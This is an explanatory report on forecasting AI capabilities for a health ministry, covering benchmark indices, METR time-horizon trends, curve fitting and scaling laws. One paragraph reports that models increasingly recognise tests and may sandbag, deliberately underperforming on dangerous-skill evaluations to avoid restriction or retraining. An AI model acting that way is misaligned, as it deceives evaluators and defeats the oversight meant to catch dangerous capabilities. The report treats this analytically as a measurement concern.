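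The exceptions could matter more to the health ministry than the rule, because a criminal needs a model that is capable in only one field. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value while being very capable in its own field. Epoch's separate cyber index includes many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so the ministry would do better to watch that one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four parts and finds large differences between them. In summer 2026 the best models were about level with skilled generalists at agentic work, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence. These human levels are uncertain, however, because four of the ten runs of the calculation placed them slightly differently.

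### Gaps in the public record

An index can only combine published results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data, because the data did not support the forecast. The audit covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR's measurements cover 26 systems, all of them closed. Anyone estimating how much the time horizon lengthens when training compute grows tenfold therefore has seven data points, none from an open-weight model.

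Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's task suite has a bias, all 52 share it, and there is no comparable programme to check them against.

That percentage probably overstates the problem. METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and 26 systems with two horizons each would account for exactly 52 results. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. Costa also chose the sample to connect computing power with capability, whereas Ho and colleagues found 1,324 scores when they looked for benchmark results in general. The shortage is limited to results on long tasks with human working times attached.

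The audit's third finding is that METR's new task suite spreads models' horizons further apart than the old one. Costa compared the logarithms of seven models' horizons on the two suites. If the new suite had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope of the new values against the old would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model with ten times another's horizon on the old suite would have about sixteen times the other's horizon on the new one. A forecaster who combined old values for early models with new values for recent ones in a single trend line could mistake part of this stretching for faster progress.

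With only seven models, the estimate is rough, and the lower end of the interval is close to 1. Costa estimates that a comparison would need about 31 models to detect a stretch of 10% reliably. The choice of scale can also change the result. For six models tested on both MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on the logistic scale that Epoch's index uses, but 1.31 in plain percentages.

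Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. Costa says plainly that the sample is a selection of systems, not a complete count, so the percentages describe only the 62 systems in it. The finding that compute figures are missing is the firmest part, since it doesn't depend on any statistical model.

### Scores that are too low

This report has so far taken published scores at face value, but a score also depends on how the model was set up for the test, which can matter as much as the model itself. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during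 a long task. The foundation explains both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with its rivals, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do, because anyone who can use OpenAI's features can get that performance. A planner who saw only the standard result would have thought that Astra could not yet do more than a third of the test. Many public scores come from one standard setup, and nobody knows how many of them similarly understate what a model can do.

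Safeguards cause a similar error. Claude Fable 5 has filters that block some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could either count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) met refusals or fallbacks on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Both scoring methods measure the product that customers get, but they can miss what the model would do for someone who had got past the filters. Because the filters are there to prevent misuse, the error is likely to be largest on the skills that the ministry is worried about.

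The strongest model may not be open to public testing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a limited group of trusted users. Independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, so they could not check Anthropic's claim that it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Anthropic did the same in November 2026 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A public record of released models therefore lags behind the most capable models that exist. This matters to the ministry if an attacker steals such a model or gets access to it under false pretences, but otherwise the public versions are closer to what the ministry will face.

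A model can also score below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and nobody can identify it from a low score alone. A model has little reason to sandbag on an ordinary mathematics benchmark, since its training rewarded right answers. Sandbagging is a greater concern on tests of dangerous skills, where a high score could lead the developer to restrict or retrain the model. Better prompts and tools may not help, because the model could still hold back.

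### Scores that are too high

The opposite error has two main causes. One is contamination, where test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a model can recall answers it should have worked out. Keeping questions secret helps, and Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% during the September revisions for this reason. But outsiders can't inspect hidden questions for errors like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

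The other cause is tuning to the test, which is a risk for any well-known benchmark, including METR's suite. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble those in the test without copying any of them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the closed ones. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch tries to limit this by running its own tests and by using leaderboards that report every result.

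An index built from many benchmarks is harder to inflate than a single test, but it can still be misleading about everyday work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. This is good evidence that a high index value doesn't mean a model is ready to replace staff. It is less reassuring for the ministry, because someone breaking into a hospital network doesn't need work that a manager would accept.

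## How far a trend can be extended

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. The simplest way to forecast them is to extend the line, but the date this gives for reaching a particular time horizon can be off by years.

### From a doubling time to a date

The calculation counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target, then multiplies by the doubling time *T*:

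$$\text{days} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current}}\right)$$

On 8 May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon gets there after about 440 days, in July 2027. Other published figures give other dates:

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Date reached |
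|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 89 days | about 300 | March 2027 |
| 16 hours | 131 days | about 440 | July 2027 |
| 16 hours | 207 days | about 700 | April 2028 |
| 8.5 hours | 131 days | about 560 | November 2027 |
| 55 hours | 131 days | about 210 | December 2026 |

METR's interval for the same model runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. These dates show how sensitive the answer is to its inputs and are not predictions. Combining the extremes would widen the range further, to September 2026 through October 2028.

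If the true starting horizon is half the assumed one, every forecast date moves later by one doubling time, however distant the target. But an error in the doubling time has a larger effect on the dates of more distant targets. The fastest and slowest doubling times in the table give dates 400 days apart for a horizon of one working month, and about 820 days apart for a working year of 2,000 hours.

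*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when models would reach both of these task lengths, as well as a working day and a working week. It gives a range for each date by resampling the models 10,000 times. The range reflects uncertainty from which models happen to be in the sample, but not from METR's choice of tasks. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

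### Choosing where the trend begins

All the published doubling times below come from METR's chart. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the first two with their 95% intervals, and METR published the third in January 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
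| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The 207 days in the worked case is close to the seven months Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025. The intervals for the first two rows do not overlap, so the choice of starting year matters more here than statistical error.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. In METR's corrected data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 had 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 190 days from GPT-4 to o1, about every 100 days from o1 to Opus 4.6, and about every 90 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Over the whole period, it doubled every 141 days.

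A long window averages an older, slower pace with the recent one. A short window picks up a change sooner, but it contains few models, so one unusually good model near the end can tilt the whole line. *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first hint of a faster pace, a doubling every three to five months, was based on only six data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's figure for 2024 onwards was 89 days. New models explain part of the difference, and METR's change of tasks also made the line steeper.

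The 196-day figure for the long series also combines old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest on the new suite, with new values for later models. The series has a gap at the recent end because METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its fits. This keeps out unreliable measurements, but it also removes the models most likely to show that progress has sped up.

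The early part of the series may also make the old pace look faster than it was, because it includes the range up to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy for AI. Each doubling took longer in that range than in the harder one that followed, so progress may have sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

The right window depends on the purpose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the figure since 2023 because AI systems have helped with research during those years, and that help is what the paper models. The health ministry has no such reason to prefer one window, so it could run its plan with both 89 and 196 days and see which decisions change. A replacement project that would finish too late at either speed needs interim measures.

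### S-curves and faster curves

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in each period. An S-curve starts in much the same way, but its growth slows after the midpoint, called the inflection, and it levels off at a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection was at 6 June 2025, which would mean that the fastest growth was already over. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, but said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

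The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's curve, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's by about 18. But METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, where missing GPT-2 by a factor of two counts as much as missing GPT-5 by a factor of two. The S-curve fits the horizon in minutes, so the few longest horizons determine almost all of the fit. Measuring the error in minutes favors the S-curve because it was chosen to minimize that error. It also has one more adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

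Later models provide a better test. The ceiling of this kind of S-curve is twice its height at the inflection. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4, which xAI released that July, had an estimated horizon of 110 minutes. The curve must therefore have reached roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, although the interval around that estimate included 200.

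After the paper appeared, METR estimated time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Those figures come from the second suite, which gives recent models longer horizons, so a fair ceiling to compare them with would be between four and five hours. The intervals start at 5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview, both above that ceiling, so the simple S-curve was wrong within months.

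Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-wave model, which has held up better. It multiplies base ability, which comes mostly from larger models and more data, by a gain from training models to reason. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so measurements from before that month can't rule out a levelling-off.

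They do suggest that both projections were too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours, it would have been a little over 7 hours in May 2026, below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. METR's November update is the first evidence from the period when the two projections should diverge. It found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau, at least on tasks that a program can check.

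Other forecasters have fitted curves that grow faster than exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for this is that later doublings may need less new skill, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one. Another is that AI may speed up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI's help, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

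Forecasts from these faster curves have been no more accurate. A commenter in tdo's thread took the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and read off a time horizon of 4 hours at 80% success for the end of 2025. The actual figure for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. A personal newsletter, *AGI Progress Journal*, later calculated a doubling time of 49 days from just two models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and fitted an accelerating curve that reached 60 hours in July 2026. METR then corrected its statistics, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The newsletter's forecast is nearly impossible to score, because cheating left METR with three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The forecast was about right by the middle figure and off by a factor of five by the lowest.

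*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* helps to explain why people can disagree this much over one chart. The analysis estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, much as Epoch's index does with whole benchmarks, and then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit about equally well. The post gives these dates for a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon at 50% success:

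| Shape of growth | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which came out faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
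| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

These dates are not directly comparable with those in the worked case, because the data end with GPT-5.2 and the post handles task difficulty differently. The differences between the rows are more informative. The dates on which the three growing curves reach one month span ten months, while the dates on which they reach 125 years span more than two and a half years. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely constrained that date.

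A METR researcher replied that the post had left out models from before 2023, and that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would probably fit the whole record best. The analyst added the older models and found that the four shapes still fit about equally well. The older data had a visible kink, which no single smooth curve followed well.

The date also depends on how reliable the model has to be. If it must succeed on 80% of randomly chosen one-month tasks, the post's exponential forecast moves from September 2028 to October 2030. The size of that delay is disputed, since a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

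The ministry's project takes two years, and over that period the three growing curves differ by months, so the choice among them matters less than it would for a longer project. If the S-curve is right, the capability might not arrive at all. But the S-curve fits no better than the others, and the ministry would be taking a large risk if it relied on that curve and did nothing.

### Why progress might slow, and what could keep it going

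The best reason to expect a slowdown is how developers achieved the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training computation to 50%, that is a fiftyfold increase even if the total stays the same. The developer can't repeat that increase, and afterwards reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training computation. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

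This agrees with Ge and colleagues, who note that technologies tend to improve fastest soon after their introduction and that reasoning models date only from late 2024. On Epoch's index, models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as the frontier, which gives some idea of how fast progress might be without that boost. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Progress could therefore slow first on work that needs judgement, while continuing in coding and mathematics.

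The usual reply to the objection that technologies follow S-curves is that another technology starts to climb as the first one flattens, so the thing people care about keeps improving. Over a long enough period, the successive S-curves look like a steady trend. The history of the METR chart fits this description, since reasoning training arrived at about the time many researchers thought that larger models were bringing less improvement.

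Ge and colleagues model a trend as the product of a fixed set of technologies, each following an S-curve, with inflections at regular intervals. They prove that growth is exponential at first, when the growth rates of all the technologies add up. Each time a technology levels off, total growth slows, until the last one flattens and growth stops. The trend stays exponential only if new technologies join about as fast as old ones level off, and nothing guarantees this.

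*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay against premature predictions of a plateau, gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did level off. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for the next generation of their technology, but funding doesn't guarantee that a suitable idea exists.

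The essay's main point is that forecasters often announce a levelling-off too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stop falling, and official forecasts kept expecting the growth of solar power to flatten. For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more is

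$$\frac{a}{a+x}$$

The essay dates the present era of AI from 2019. After seven years, the trend has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within the next two.

But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. According to the essay, the trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. If that was when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, the trend is about two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again within two years. The law doesn't indicate whether that change would be a slowdown or another speed-up. It is a reasonable guard against overconfidence, but it is too imprecise for planning a hospital network.

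### What other technologies suggest

Many technologies have improved exponentially, so their history can show how far ahead such trends are worth extending. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They forecast later costs from many past dates, using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost at each date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with the actual costs.

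Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where *μ* is the drift, a steady yearly improvement, and *n* is a random shock. The important feature is that shocks last. When someone fits an ordinary straight line, a bad year is a blip and the next year is expected back on the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the bad year ended. A forecaster should therefore extend the trend from the latest value and not from the fitted line.

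Farmer and Lafond count the error of a forecast in typical yearly shocks, whose size they estimate from the same data. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, the formula is

$$\text{expected squared error} = c\left(\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \tau\right), \qquad c = \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

The term *τ* comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The term *τ*²/*m* comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows faster because a wrong drift pushes the forecast further off in the same direction every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. The factor *c* allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks, and it matters only when *m* is small.

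For AI, *m* is only 7, the number of yearly changes in METR's series from 2019 to 2026. The typical error is therefore 1.3 shocks for a forecast one year ahead, 2.0 for two years and 6.0 for ten. Using only the data since 2023 leaves three yearly changes, and the formula then divides by zero. Three changes are too few to estimate the size of the shocks well enough for the expected error to be finite.

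Under this model, more frequent measurements, such as quarterly data, would give a forecaster a much better estimate of the size of the shocks but not of the average drift, which depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. Thirty AI models released over three years therefore provide only three years of evidence about the underlying speed. For the same reason, choosing a window amounts to choosing the first value.

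Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, roughly three-quarters the size of their yearly improvement on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons behaved the same way, a two-year forecast based on seven years of data would typically be wrong by about a year and a half of progress. A capability the ministry expected in two years could easily arrive in six months or three and a half years.

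That is a rough guide at best. Time horizons have grown almost sevenfold a year since 2023, while DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. METR's points also lie very close to their line, which may mean that the shocks are smaller than assumed here. But a random walk with a strong drift tends to stay near a straight line too.

The model makes several assumptions that may not suit AI:

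- The drift stays constant. If AI is speeding up its own development, or if the gains from reinforcement learning are about to run out, the errors could be much larger.
- Shocks in different years are independent. Farmer and Lafond found that they tend to carry over from one year to the next, and a second version of their formula allows for this with wider errors.
- The unit stays the same. A kilowatt-hour in 1990 is a kilowatt-hour today, but METR has changed its tasks, and an extra hour of task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty.
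- The technology goes on improving. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies without a statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They also studied costs and not capabilities.

Even so, their work partly supports both sides. Technology trends were steady enough to be worth extending, and they did not change direction so often that forecasting was useless. But a single date without a range poorly summarizes what a planner can learn from such a trend.

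Forecasting from something other than calendar time may not help much either. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which assume that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction by a similar amount. If the same is true of AI, agreement between a forecast based on computing power and one based on time is only weak evidence that they are right, because both could be wrong together.

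### Which height on the line is dangerous

Even if the line continues and a model reaches a horizon of 167 hours in July 2027, the ministry still won't know whether that model could break into its hospitals. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but argues that people mostly want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given point. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity can fall along a smooth line for years, but nobody could have used the line to work out how well a model at a given point would play chess without running the model.

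The objection is strongest for harms that have never happened. No past case shows what time horizon an AI system would need to overpower a government, so we cannot infer when a system could do it from a forecast of when horizons will reach 167 or 2,000 hours. Time horizons are easier to interpret than perplexity because they refer to work that people do, but the tasks used to measure them are mostly self-contained software exercises.

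The ministry is in a better position because it can run tests. It can have each new model attack test copies of its old network and record how far the model gets, for instance whether it finds a way in, obtains an administrator's password or reaches the patient records. These records would show partial progress even when an attack fails. After several models, the ministry would have a short trend of its own, measured on the kind of attack it fears. That trend would have all the problems of a short series, and the ministry would have to start testing well before any model succeeded.

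## Forecasting from computing power and algorithms

Unlike a trend line through past time horizons, input methods can, at least in principle, show what would happen if growth in AI companies' computing power slowed, because they start from what goes into a model.

### Scaling laws and what they predict

To get from inputs to performance, forecasters rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to small, cheap training runs and use to predict large, expensive ones. The best-known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

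$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the piece that actually came next a probability of *e*⁻², or about 14%.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model.
- *D* is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words).
- *E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
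- *A* and *α* describe how much worse a model does for having limited size, and how fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for limited training text.

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so a hundredfold increase allows ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text. If both exponents were 0.3, this would halve the part of the loss above *E*. Halving it again would take another hundredfold increase.

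The formula predicts loss fairly well for runs that don't use far more compute than the ones it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the original runs well, but that its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute grows. *Meta Models* (2026) tested it on Delphi, an open family of models that share one training recipe, using 81 small runs to forecast seven larger ones. The largest used 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The 2022 formula missed by 0.149 on average, equivalent to misjudging the typical probability by 16%. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018, or about 2%.

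A small error in loss can still mean a large error in compute, because the curve is nearly flat at large scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the formula that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast date for reaching that loss would differ by one and a half to three years. Part of the difference arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, which better software can fix. But in a constructed example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

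### Why a skill can appear suddenly

Like perplexity, loss is an average over all kinds of text, so even a perfect forecast of it would not be enough for the health ministry.

Success at a long task can also jump while the underlying error falls smoothly. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps, the model has to get every one right, and its errors are independent. Its chance of success is then its accuracy per step, multiplied by itself 50 times:

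| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Counting only completed break-ins would show almost no progress until the model's accuracy on each step passed 90%, and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step would reveal the improvement earlier. Retries let the rise start at a lower accuracy per attempt. If the model can notice a failed step and try it once more, 90% accuracy per attempt becomes 99% per step, and it completes 60% of its break-ins.

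Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of this suddenness is real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then did much better. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and about eight times the training compute, beat chance.

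In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. In their addition example, larger models got more of the digits right, so the improvement looks gradual if partly correct answers get credit (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six tasks where ability seemed to emerge suddenly, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they had also seen jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, and they couldn't predict from the falling loss at what scale a jump would come. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls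 below a certain threshold, even on smooth metrics.

The dispute matters less to the ministry than it might seem, because the two kinds of score serve different purposes. An all-or-nothing score is right for judging present danger, since a break-in that fails just short of the patient records leaves them safe. A score with partial credit, where it works, is better for early warning.

### Predicting test scores from smaller models

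More recent research tries to forecast scores on named tests directly, and it works best over short distances. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and *C* is training compute. Their forecasts for larger models were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest model used in the fit, which is little more than a year's growth if compute grows fivefold a year. They also left out results within five points of guessing because those were too noisy, so their method can't forecast a skill that the smaller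 models don't yet show.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. As models grew, scores on the other tasks fell, rose before falling, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up also mattered. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. These results don't contradict Krajewski and colleagues, who chose popular tests and dropped results near chance. But a forecaster should check that a task scales predictably before relying on a formula for it.

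A more flexible method can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many past models, so the network didn't have to assume the same curve shape for every task. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve.

A skill is harder to forecast when every small model scores close to zero on it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, for instance with half of the words hidden. Without help, the Delphi models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%.

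They found that more help acts much like more compute, so one formula can cover both. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where *C* is now the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and *σ* is the logistic function again. The version they used also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. They fit it to small models at many levels of help, then set *H* to zero to forecast how a large model will do on its own.

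The largest Delphi model, with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9%. Using only models with at most a thousandth of that compute, the best hinted forecast came within 3 points of the actual score, while a standard scaling law was 13 points too low. In that variant, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each choice of word. Across several model families and tests, simpler hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

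That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than real forecasting. The researchers left out cases where every model in a family scored zero on the unaided test, since a forecast of zero is trivially right in those cases. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which cases those are, and needs to know how often the method would predict a success that never comes. The largest Delphi model also used only one twenty-fifth of the compute Google used for PaLM in 2022.

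The ministry could still borrow the idea by giving each new model a map of its test network, or the password to the first server, and recording how much help the model needs to finish the break-in. If that amount kept shrinking, the ministry would have a warning before any model succeeded unaided. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to be useful for long tasks of this kind, but they haven't tested them on such tasks.

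For tasks that AI can't do at all, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) proposes reasoning from the human brain. Thirty years of human learning take roughly 10²⁴ operations, and AI companies already train with more than that, so they must lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one would take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous limit on what evolution could have used, and that AI developers have spent up to 10³⁰ so far. If the number needed is equally likely to fall at any of the fifteen powers of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to 10% for doubts about the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above that because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

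The figure depends almost entirely on the "equally likely" assumption, for which there is little evidence. But the essay makes a fair point that forecasts based on existing trends can miss new abilities. It reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do that doesn't include programming, mathematics or question answering, so anyone who extrapolated from the abilities in that table would have missed most of what mattered by 2025.

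### Effective compute

Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but less than a quarter as much training text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests because the team divided the compute better between model size and training text.

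Forecasters call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency: developers need less compute to reach the same performance. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. After two years, effective compute has grown by a factor of (5 × 3)², or 225. If efficiency grows sixteenfold a year instead, effective compute grows by a factor of (5 × 16)², or 6,400. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 28 after two years and by more than 4,000 after five.

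Both efficiency rates are within the range of published estimates. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies Epoch's capability index, give a central estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. They first used families of models that share a training recipe to measure how much capability rises with compute alone, then credited the rest of the rise at the frontier to better algorithms. The less compute seems to help, the more this method credits to algorithms, and three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave very different results.

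The estimate also depends on which models are studied. Ho and colleagues found a gain of about ninefold a year when they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models. The performance measure should matter too, because an estimate based on loss would miss most of the improvement from training a model further after it has learned to predict text, which benchmark scores include. The gain from better algorithms may also be larger for big training runs than for small ones, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

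But the disagreement is less serious for forecasting capability than it looks. The table combines each LLaMA estimate with fivefold yearly growth in compute. It uses the original paper's units, in which frontier models improved by about 0.55 a year.

| Family behind the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Capability from more compute | Capability from better algorithms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
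| LLaMA | 5 times | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

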